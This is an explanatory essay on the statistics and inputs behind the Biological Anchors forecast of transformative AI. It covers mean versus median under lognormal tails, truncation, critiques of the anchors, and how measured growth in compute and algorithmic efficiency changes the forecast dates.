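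A sound method can give some probability to outcomes that turn out to be wrong. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a day that stays dry hasn't necessarily made a mistake. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much such an outcome should lower our confidence in a method. Suppose two methods seem equally likely to be the sound one, and only one of them gave any probability, t, to outcomes we later rule out. We should multiply the odds on that method by 1 − t. If t is 10%, the probability that it is the sound one falls only from 50% to 47%.

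An implausible tail is much stronger evidence against the central estimate if the forecaster already knew the facts that rule the tail out, as the surveyor did. The method then failed to use what the forecaster knew, and that failure may also have distorted the central estimate. Whether it did depends on what produced the tail. How much the tail matters also depends on which central estimate we mean.

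### Mean and median

The median is the value with half the probability on each side. The mean is the average of all outcomes, weighted by their probability. When an estimate spans many orders of magnitude, the two can be very far apart.

A lognormal distribution forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If its standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, about 68% of the probability is within a factor of 100 of the median. Each outcome equals e^x times the median for some x. One order of magnitude is a change in x of 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, so the standard deviation σ of x is 4.605. The probability density at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²).

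To find the mean, we multiply the size of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Each product can be rewritten as

e^x × e^(−x²/2σ²) = e^(σ²/2) × e^(−(x − σ²)²/2σ²)

Multiplying out the square on the right confirms that the two sides are equal. The right-hand side is the original bell curve, moved up by σ² and multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Moving a curve doesn't change the area under it, so

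mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2) = e^10.6 ≈ 40,000

The moved curve also shows which outcomes the mean comes from. Its centre is at σ², or 21.2, which is 9.2 orders of magnitude above the median. Half of the mean comes from outcomes above that point, which have a combined probability of about two in a million. Nobody knows enough about brains or training to say whether that probability should be two in a million or two in a billion. The mean therefore depends mostly on a choice of curve that people usually make for convenience.

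Removing the top 10% of outcomes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest to total 100% moves the median to the point that originally had 45% of the probability below it. On a bell curve, this point is 0.126 standard deviations below the original median. That is 0.25 orders of magnitude here, or a factor of about 1.8.

The effect on the mean is far larger. The top 10% begins 1.28 standard deviations above the median, or 2.56 orders of magnitude. The centre of the moved curve is at 9.21, so the cut is

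(9.21 − 2.56) ÷ 2 = 3.32

standard deviations below it. Only 0.044% of a bell curve is that far down. Dividing by 0.9, to scale up what remains, gives 0.049%, so the new mean is about 1/2,000 of the old one.

| Outcomes removed | Median falls by a factor of | Average on a log scale falls by a factor of | Mean falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.06 | 1.13 | 87 |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2,000 |

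An implausible tail is therefore a strong reason to distrust a mean but, by itself, a weak reason to distrust a median. Cotra and Carlsmith both report medians. Cotra's distribution has no meaningful mean, because she gave a 10% probability to all her anchors being too low. She had no way to estimate the computation needed in that case, so she drew that 10% at an arbitrary place on her chart.

### What truncation can repair

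Truncation means removing outcomes we know are impossible and scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. It works when outside knowledge rules out the tail without casting doubt on the assumptions behind the central estimate.

Suppose someone ignores energy when estimating the FLOP/s needed to match a brain's abilities, and gets a median of 1e15 with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. About 1.1% of the probability is then above 7e21 FLOP/s, the ceiling from Landauer's limit. Removing that 1.1% lowers the median by only 9%, but it lowers the mean from 2e25, which is far above the ceiling, to 4e19. If the median came from a sensible count of synapses and spikes, the ceiling is no reason to change it.

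Cutting off an implausible tail doesn't correct an estimate if the mistake that produced the tail also set the centre. Suppose someone assumes that neurons fire 100 times a second on average, and is 90% sure that the true figure is between 10 and 1,000. An average of 1,000 is absurd, so they cut the distribution off at 300, roughly the rate that certain cortical cells can reach. The median falls to about 70. But Lennie's energy calculation gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second for the neocortex, so the median is still more than 400 times too high. The estimator used the firing rate of a busy neuron as the average for all neurons, and has to replace that assumption and start again because it shifted the whole distribution.

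To tell which case we are in, we can find the input that produced the tail, correct it, and see whether the centre moves.

### Totals that were already affordable

Cotra came close to truncating the low end of the Bio Anchors distribution. AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP had cost around $1 million, and companies would have paid far more for a transformative model. She therefore assigned a probability of about zero to 1e23 FLOP or less being enough. She left totals above 1e27 unchanged. Between 1e23 and 1e27, she reduced the probabilities by a fraction that shrinks steadily on a logarithmic scale, so a total of 1e25 kept half its original probability.

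This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the others. An anchor with 30% of its probability on wrong outcomes should keep only 70% of its weight, relative to an anchor with none on them. Scaling each anchor back up to its old weight would have been a mistake, because it would have moved the lifetime anchor's lost probability to higher totals. Cotra did lower the weights, but she described the evidence against the lifetime anchor as almost a factor of two, and losing 30% should reduce its weight by a factor of only about 1.4. Since its final weight is 5%, correcting this would add about two percentage points at most.

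Her final weights imply that the adjustment removed between 4% and 7% of the whole distribution. It was also reasonable, since the lack of a transformative model in 2020 is little evidence of, for instance, how long a lesson has to last. The lifetime anchor's low tail, however, does reveal a problem with its median, because both come from the assumption that machines learn almost as efficiently as people, apart from a fixed penalty. Lowering that anchor's weight addresses the problem better than only trimming the tail.

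The adjustment applies only to the algorithms of 2020, and Cotra notes that better algorithms could later bring the requirement below 1e23 FLOP. The adjustment also assumes that somebody would have tried to train a transformative model. By 2020 nobody had used 1e26 FLOP in a single training run, so the lack of a transformative model was only indirect evidence that 1e26 FLOP wouldn't be enough.

### Anchors that cancel

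Cotra removed nothing at the high end. Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out. He writes that the model's estimates barely change if you keep only the most plausible anchor, with a horizon of hours to days.

We can check this roughly by replacing each anchor with its published median and using Cotra's weights. We have to leave out the 10% assigned to totals above every anchor, since it has no median.

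| Anchors kept | Median FLOP | Average on a log scale | Mean FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3e34 | 3.5e34 | 1e40 |
| All except evolution | 3e34 | 5e33 | 2e37 |
| All except evolution and lifetime | 3e34 | 1e34 | 2e37 |
| Medium horizon only | 3e34 | 3e34 | 3e34 |

Alexander is right about the median, although this table makes it look steadier than it is because the real anchors are wide distributions. If each anchor is a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, dropping the evolution anchor lowers the median by a factor of about four, and dropping both extremes lowers it by a factor of about two. Even a factor of four changes the forecast date by only about a year at the growth rate he attributes to the model.

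The medium-horizon anchor stays in the middle because the three lower anchors have 35% of the weight between them, and the two higher anchors, together with the 10% for even larger totals, also have 35%. How far away the extremes are barely affects the median, which would be almost the same whether the evolution total were 1e41 or 1e60.

Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022), contains a test that looks tougher, but the result could pass it and still depend heavily on each input. Alexander gave the genome anchor no weight and the other five 20% each. He also assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in computing prices, a lower limit on the share of national income spent on training, and faster algorithmic progress. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But the new weights put 40% below the medium-horizon anchor and 40% above it, so that anchor was still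 exactly in the middle. The other changes partly offset one another, because faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward and the rest push it back.

Errors reliably cancel when something guarantees that they are equal and opposite. A chemist whose balance has arms of slightly different lengths can remove the resulting error by weighing a sample once in each pan and combining the readings. Bio Anchors has no similar guarantee, because nothing connects the length of a human childhood with the number of worms in the soil. How far its errors offset each other depends on the weights Cotra chose by judgement, and she thought other weights were defensible. For example, she could see someone giving 25% instead of 10% to totals above every anchor. In the version with bell curves, that change alone raises the median about 25-fold. Alexander himself found it hard to tell whether the averaging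 had worked as intended or was just lucky.

Even if the extremes cancelled out perfectly, that would show only that the central estimate doesn't depend on them. The medium-horizon anchor could still be wrong if its assumptions about model size, training data or the length of a lesson are wrong.

### Rival hypotheses or repeated measurements

An implausible tail casts the most doubt on the central estimate when a single method produced the whole distribution. If a thermometer sometimes reads 400 degrees indoors, we should doubt it when it reads 20. The tail casts less doubt when the distribution combines different people's theories, because one silly theory doesn't discredit the others.

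David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Bio Anchors in April 2020, thought of the anchors as measurements of the same quantity. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his objection that averaging their distributions throws information away. In principle, he wrote, uncertain measurements of one value should be combined by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result. For two bell curves, this gives a narrower bell curve, centred on an average of their centres that is weighted towards the more precise curve. If the original curves are far apart, the new centre can be in a region that is unlikely under both.

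If the two most extreme anchors, lifetime at 1e28 FLOP and evolution at 1e41, are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, the product of their distributions is centred at 3e34, which is also the median of the medium-horizon anchor. This match is a coincidence and does not confirm the medium-horizon estimate. If counting insects and fish raised the evolution total to 1e43, the centre would move to 3e35.

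Roodman wanted to find the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors rather than apply the rule mechanically. He came to favour a single framework with two levels of training: a lower level in which a network or an animal learns, and an upper level in which researchers or evolution search for better designs.

Commenters on his review replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses. Short and long lessons can't both describe the first transformative model, so multiplying their distributions makes no sense. Cotra's weights fit this reading, since each is her probability that the requirement is close to that anchor's estimate. On this reading, discrediting the evolution anchor should lower its weight without changing the relative weights of the others.

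The hypotheses aren't fully independent, though, because five of the six use the same estimate of the brain's computing rate. If that estimate is ten times too low, the lifetime and genome totals should both be ten times higher and the three totals based on horizons 63 times higher, while the evolution total would stay the same. An error in a shared input moves nearly every total in the same direction, so balancing high totals against low ones won't correct it.

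### A tail without a discredited calculation

Carlsmith's report also has a high tail, but the argument is much weaker against it. He gives a probability of less than 10% that matching a brain requires more than 1e21 FLOP/s. We can't rule out a requirement that high, since even the ceiling from Landauer's limit is seven times higher and rests on premises that could fail. The tail also reflects the chance that dendrites, learning or something nobody has noticed takes far more computation than he allowed, rather than the result of one strange calculation.

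Carlsmith's tail and his best-known central figure are estimates of different quantities. The tail concerns how much computation is required, while the median of about 1e15 is for running one particular type of brain model. For that type of model, he gives a 5% probability to values above 1e21. Rejecting all of that 5% would lower the median by a factor of only about 1.5, if the probability within each of his ranges is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

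### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks better tails wouldn't help, because biological anchors have no bearing on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec and others.

He argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computation AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the growth of computing power, but he knew little about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010. They did so well before then, but human-level AI didn't follow.

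Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could predict the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

In a passage that *Biological Anchors* quotes, he makes a similar point about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that the comparison is useless. He thinks comparing their FLOP/s is just as useless, but looks more reasonable because people know much less about how each uses computation.

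Alexander adds an example of his own in the same essay. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, and predicts that ships will do so when they are as big as the Moon. The longest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship lengths were doubling roughly every 18 years. Ships would need 10.8 doublings to match a Moon 350 kilometres across, which puts the first spaceship in 2052. Alexander deliberately uses a diameter ten times too small. The real figure of about 3,500 kilometres moves the date to around 2111 but doesn't make the forecast any more relevant. The scientist could also give sensible error bars, with no absurd outcomes at either end, and the central estimate would still be untrustworthy because ship length is the wrong quantity to use.

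The disagreement is therefore about whether computation is more like the length of a ship or more like something that limits progress. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, answered the comparison with watts in a reply that *Biological Anchors* also quotes. He would take a power-based forecast seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had begun to show insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure existed. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions than power does.

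Experience since 2020 supports him on the first of them. As Alexander notes, the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used in training, have mostly held. This shows that more computation makes AI better, but not that AI becomes transformative at the amount a brain or evolution used, which is the part of the forecast Yudkowsky attacks.

Both sides can find support in the history of software, as computer chess shows. Paul Christiano's comparison in *Biological Anchors* found that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world championship for chess programs with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important. But hardly any amount of computation would make the algorithms of 1995 play as well as those of 2015. A forecast based on computation will work fairly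 well if transformative AI is like winning in 1995, but it also needs to predict new ideas if transformative AI is like matching the play of 2015.

### Karnofsky's reply

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms. Bio Anchors assumes that developers will build transformative AI by trial and error on an enormous scale, and he thinks they almost certainly won't. It also treats computation as the only serious obstacle, although training data and suitable tasks may be just as hard to get. He contrasts it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Because Bio Anchors leaves out obviously important influences, he doesn't use it to find the most likely date.

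He uses it instead to judge which probabilities are hard to defend. It projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and that by 2100 they will be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. By those dates they will also have had 40 or 80 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such an unusual claim carries a burden of proof.

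| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* argues that if developers use computation at least as efficiently as nature did, they can build human-level AI by the time they have as much computation as nature used, and sooner if they are more efficient. Most worms were irrelevant, but counting them doesn't invalidate the upper bound, because leaving them out would only lower the total.

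This is a good answer to someone who says that transformative AI must be centuries away. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, who replies that such a bound assumes the method can work at all. In 2021 he suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, however much computation they got. That turned out to be wrong, but he is right that a quantity of computation is an upper bound only for a method that would succeed with that quantity. The evolution anchor comes closest to meeting this condition because evolution did succeed, though only in a world that nobody knows how to simulate with little computation.

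The same logic can't support Karnofsky's upper limit of 50% for 2036. Knowing that some amount of computation is enough doesn't show whether much less would also be enough. To argue that AI probably won't arrive by 2036, he has to treat the anchors as estimates of what is required. He does this when he says that, if tasks with long horizons turn out to be important, it is hard to imagine enough computation being available by then. He also gives reasons that don't depend on computation, such as the time needed to assemble training data, and these may be good reasons even though they don't set a bound.

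### When the tail matters to a decision

Someone who only wants to know the most likely decade for transformative AI can mostly ignore the tails. But the median is of little use for deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival, because that decision depends on the probability in the early tail.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on precautions that would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only if transformative AI arrives before 2036. The precautions are worth buying if the probability of that is above 5%. At Karnofsky's minimum of 10%, they prevent $2 billion of damage on average. If trimming the distribution lowers the probability to 2%, they prevent only $0.4 billion, which is less than they cost. The median date could be almost the same in both cases, so Cotra's treatment of totals that were already affordable matters much more for this decision than for her central forecast.

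The high tail matters to people whose plans depend on a long wait. Cotra gives a 10% probability that the requirement is larger than every anchor predicts, and she assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century in that case. That accounts for about half of her roughly 20% probability that it won't arrive by 2100. If she raised the 10% to 25%, her probability of arrival by 2100 would fall from almost 80% to about 67%.

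The average number of FLOP is rarely useful, even to someone planning a budget. At Cotra's 2020 price of about a dollar per 1e17 FLOP, a training run of 1e41 FLOP would cost 1e24 dollars. A 10% chance of needing that run adds 1e23 dollars to the average cost, but nobody would ever pay for it. Once a run is unaffordable, making it a million times more expensive makes no difference to the buyer. A buyer needs to know the probability that the requirement is within the budget, and can work that out without knowing how far the tail extends.

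## What the forecasts got wrong, and which inputs mattered

*Biological Anchors* gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, because AI hasn't changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Even if it soon does, one event can't show whether a probability was right. The inputs are easier to check, because there are now six years of data on how fast computing power and algorithms have improved.

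*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. The measured inputs are better evidence of what went wrong than these changes of opinion.

### Growth in effective computation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, extends Bio Anchors by letting AI speed up AI research. It measures progress in effective computation, the computation in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a run of 1e25 FLOP counts as 2e25. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective computation as AI able to do 20% of them, and his model's median estimate was that this increase would take three years. Alexander writes that adding AI's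 effect on AI research moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox reviewed Davidson's model using newer measurements. The table gives the yearly growth factors as Alexander reports them. The figure of 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms.

| Input | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
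| Effective computation | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would become cheaper. They left out the length of training runs, which has also grown. Their largest error was in how quickly algorithms would improve, which accounts for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale.

The number 3.6 appears twice in the table with different meanings, and the 3.6 given as expected yearly growth can't describe Bio Anchors over its whole forecast. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor's median is 3e34, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. At 3.6 times a year, developers would reach that median by about 2041. Reaching it in 2052 implies average growth of only 2.3 times a year. Cotra assumed that spending would grow more slowly after an initial surge and that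 algorithmic progress would eventually run out, so 3.6 is at best a figure for the early years. In the text, Crox puts growth in the original Davidson model at about 2.5 times a year and the measured rate at about 12.

Alexander also overstates how much the growth rates contributed to the corrected date. He writes that Crox put the new measurements into Davidson's model and got 2030. But Crox also lowered the computation needed for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Starting from a date of 2040, the new growth rates alone gave late 2034, the lower requirement alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. The requirement therefore mattered at least as much as growth in that calculation, and it was based on the share of tasks AI could do, which is much harder to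 measure than the price of a chip.

### How far each input moves the date

If effective computation grows by a constant factor each year, then

years = orders of magnitude still to cover ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

Alexander describes the gap in computing power in Bio Anchors as twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how many years it takes to close that gap, and how that number changes if the estimated requirement is a hundred times too high or too low.

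| Yearly growth | 10 orders | 12 orders | 14 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 28 | 33 | 39 |
| 3.6 | 18 | 22 | 25 |
| 10.7 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Raising annual growth from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 10.7 brings the date forward by ten years. A hundredfold error in the computing requirement moves it by about four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. Correcting only the growth rate for algorithms shortens the forecast from 22 years to 13, while correcting only the rate for physical computation shortens it to 18.

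Estimates of the brain's computing power affect the forecast date by changing how much training compute is required. In the anchors based on horizon length, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s changes the training total 63-fold. That shifts the date by a little over three years if growth is 3.6 times a year, and by less than two at the measured rate of 10.7. Carlsmith's full range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s spreads the date over 13 years at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. Research that halved this range on a logarithmic scale would remove about three and a half years of uncertainty at the measured rate. In 2020, however, a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have improved the forecast more, and probably for much less effort than working out what dendrites compute.

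Horizon length, or how long each training lesson lasts, matters about as much as Carlsmith's entire range. The medians for short and long horizons are 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP. Covering those seven orders of magnitude takes nearly 13 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, and almost seven years at 10.7 times a year. Alexander says that the differences between the horizon anchors barely register over twelve orders of magnitude, but the choice of horizon looked unimportant because Cotra's weights kept the median near the middle anchor.

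The limit on algorithmic progress was another influential input. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms could eventually reduce the requirement by at most three orders of magnitude. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, they reach that limit in a little over six years, which from 2020 means about now. Growth in physical computation has to cover the other nine orders of magnitude by itself. At a factor of 3.6 a year, that takes 16 years from 2020, instead of the 12 it would take without the limit. Someone who corrects the rate but keeps the limit therefore loses almost half of the correction.

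Growth inputs can also make the forecast date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, predicted hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Putting their median answers into Cotra's model, with her requirement unchanged, moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090, whereas later measurements support moving it earlier. The paper also shows how little the forecasters relied on the model. With their inputs, it gave about a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070, while the median superforecaster gave 3.75%.

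### The warnings in 2020 and after

Cotra's least accurate input was her estimate of algorithmic progress, and she had warned readers about it. Of the four main parts of her model, she wrote, it was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to train image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The most efficient needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet had. The computation needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year.

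She then lowered the rate, assuming a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet measure progress on a transformative model, which might also need advances in several separate abilities. This adjustment was sensible, and it explains less than half of the error. The 22 years in the example would have been 18 if she had kept the rate at 1.7, and they fall to 13 at the measured rate of 3.0. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and according to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements, than on difficult ones.

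The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weakness early. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his main complaint was that the report's elaborate structure hid a simple assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, as it had under Moore's law. If that continues for long enough, developers can afford almost any computing requirement. He added in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. He was right that the result depended on one or two inputs that had received little attention, though the assumption about cheaper computing has not been the problem so far.

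Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for computing prices and algorithms as single fixed values. In the example, twelve orders of magnitude take 22 years if algorithms improve by exactly 1.3 times a year, but between 13 and 23 years if the rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3, so nearly all of the added uncertainty is on the early side. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but her own distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median Alexander now sees.

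Hobbhahn's remedy, a wide range, was also more practical than finding the right number, and it was the best answer available with so little data. Cotra knew of only one other paper that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, and most of what it covered predated modern neural networks.

Another questionable input is Cotra's estimate that AI in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a criticism of this estimate from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra's reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so the same comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

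This is a problem because the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020 and so needs a starting estimate for that year, but the estimate of 2.5 orders of magnitude doesn't depend on the date. If it had been fair in 2000, twenty years of progress at Cotra's own rate of 1.3 times a year would have reduced the gap by a factor of 190, leaving almost nothing of it by 2020. The possible error is still modest, since progress would cover 2.5 orders of magnitude in four and a half years at 3.6 times a year and in about two and a half years at 10.7 times a year.

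### What counts as algorithmic progress

The measured figure of 3× a year is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI collects estimates in its newsletter, most of them for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. Another Ho-led paper, from 2025, got 6×, 10× or 20× depending on the method. Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found a median of 16× a year, but a weighted average of the same results was nearly 60×. The newsletter's author guesses 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

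The data are thin, and extrapolating from a single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million, over a year.

The estimates also measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Latecomers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. But someone has to train the teacher first, so this saving can't help much with the first transformative model, which is what Bio Anchors is meant to forecast.

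At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) counts only improvements to the core learning algorithm. It estimates a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the move to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. That gain is about 30% a year, the same rate that supposedly made Cotra's forecast wrong. The rest of the progress came from better data, longer contexts and more efficient use of hardware.

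A small program called nanochat matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), better use of the hardware (2.5) and better data (8). Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is a hundredfold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year. This split is a guess, but it shows how someone could honestly report either a slow or a fast rate from the same history, depending on which factors they count.

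Some of the measured progress in algorithms may come from growth in computation itself. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. If the advantage keeps growing at that rate, increasing computation 3.6-fold a year would raise measured efficiency about 1.7-fold a year without any new ideas. The two rows that multiply to 10.7 would then not be independent, and a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 1e18 FLOP, while large models use more than 1e25.

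The choice of definition greatly affects the date. The last column below is based on the assumptions that physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 each year and that developers in 2020 had twelve orders of magnitude to cover.

| What the estimate counts | Gain per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3 | 2038 |
| Pre-training, Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 2032 |
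| All training, the newsletter's guess | 10 | 2028 |
| Catch-up, Scher's median | 16 | 2027 |
| Catch-up, Scher's weighted average | about 60 | 2025 |

The last date has passed, so either 60 times a year isn't the rate of progress towards a transformative model, or the requirement is larger than the example assumes. The first explanation seems likely, because the 60-times figure measures catch-up. Even without that row, the dates span eleven years, compared with only seven for Carlsmith's whole range for the brain at the measured growth rate.

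### The anchors beside current models

The requirement can also be tested, although the developers of the strongest 2026 models don't publish how much computation they used. Epoch AI earlier projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8e25 FLOP, which is less than the median requirement for any of the six anchors. If that figure grew 3.6 times in another year, the largest run of 2026 would use about 3e26 FLOP, and the true figure could easily be several times higher.

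The anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to multiply this figure by six years of algorithmic progress:

| Gain per year | Effective FLOP in 2026 | Anchor medians passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.4e27 | None |
| 3 | 2e29 | Lifetime (1e28) |
| 10 | 3e32 | Lifetime and short horizon (1e31) |

The lifetime anchor is now hard to defend. Even ignoring better algorithms, a training run of 3e26 FLOP uses about 300 times the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, by Cotra's figures. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers have also passed the anchor's median, which includes a large penalty for inefficient learning. An existing model might still prove transformative, since new technology takes time to spread, but that becomes less likely with each larger model.

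Whether the short-horizon anchor has failed depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander instead considers it ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds but are still not transformative. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". Cotra uses the word for the length of a lesson in training, while Alexander uses it for the length of a task that a trained model can complete. A model that learned from short lessons and can do long tasks is evidence for short lessons.

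According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found by early 2026 that AI models could do tasks that take people hours and were close to doing tasks that take a full day.

We can compare this with Cotra's formula. Take a model that uses a trillion parameters and 1e14 FLOP per second of experience, and suppose that every lesson had to last a day, or 86,400 seconds:

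1e14 × 86,400 × 1,700 × (1e12)^0.8 ≈ 6e31 FLOP

That is about 300 times the effective computation of a 2026 run, if algorithms have improved threefold each year, and about 200,000 times its physical computation. So models probably didn't need day-long lessons throughout training to get close to doing day-long tasks. This weakens the case for the long-horizon anchor, with its median lesson of a year, and makes the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP hard to defend as a best guess. It doesn't refute either anchor, since learning a new job over months may need much longer lessons than a day's work does.

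Some of the recent gain also came from an input that Bio Anchors lacks, the extra computation models use when they reason at length before answering. Developers have trained models to do this since 2024. Alexander sees a bend in the trend for task length at that point, but thinks it is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Because of this extra computation, training computation alone is a less complete measure of ability than it was in 2020.

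The genome and medium-horizon anchors will soon face a harder test. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, and that electrical power is likely to be the first constraint, followed by chip production. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, ten years of progress would make such a run worth about 1e34 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is above the genome anchor's median of 3e33 FLOP and within a factor of three of the medium-horizon anchor's median.

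### Testing the method on machine vision

The method can be tested before 2030. Jacob Cannell, who had made a rival forecast based on brains, objected that Bio Anchors never tried to account for what had already happened. He argued that it could have applied its assumptions to abilities machines already had, such as recognising images or speech, to see whether they gave the right amount of computation. He suspected that they would give far too much, but did not run the test himself. Epoch AI makes the related criticism that models of this kind usually forecast only human-level AI, with no milestones along the way, so there is little to check them against and little chance to improve them.

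A rough version of Cannell's test is possible with the image classifier ResNet-152, which took about 1e19 FLOP to train. Suppose that the visual cortex is 1% of the brain, and apply Cotra's assumptions to it. A network doing the same work would need 1e14 FLOP/s and about 3e12 parameters, and would have to see 1.8e13 pictures. At a tenth of a second per picture, training would take

1e14 × 0.1 × 1.8e13 ≈ 2e26 FLOP

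This is nearly twenty million times too high. But sorting photographs is only a small part of what the visual cortex does. If that task takes up 1% of the region, the prediction falls to 4e22 FLOP, which is still about 4,000 times too high.

The error comes mostly from using the brain to set the size of the network. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters and takes 1e10 FLOP per picture. With those numbers, the same formula gives 3e19 FLOP, within a factor of three of the actual figure. So the rule for training data worked well here, but the comparison with the brain did not, unless sorting photographs uses far less than 1% of the visual cortex. Nobody knows the right share, and Carlsmith had the same difficulty when he scaled up from image classifiers.

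If the estimated requirement for a transformative model were also 4,000 times too high, correcting it would bring the date forward by six or seven years at growth of 3.6 times a year, or by three or four years at growth of 10.7 times a year.
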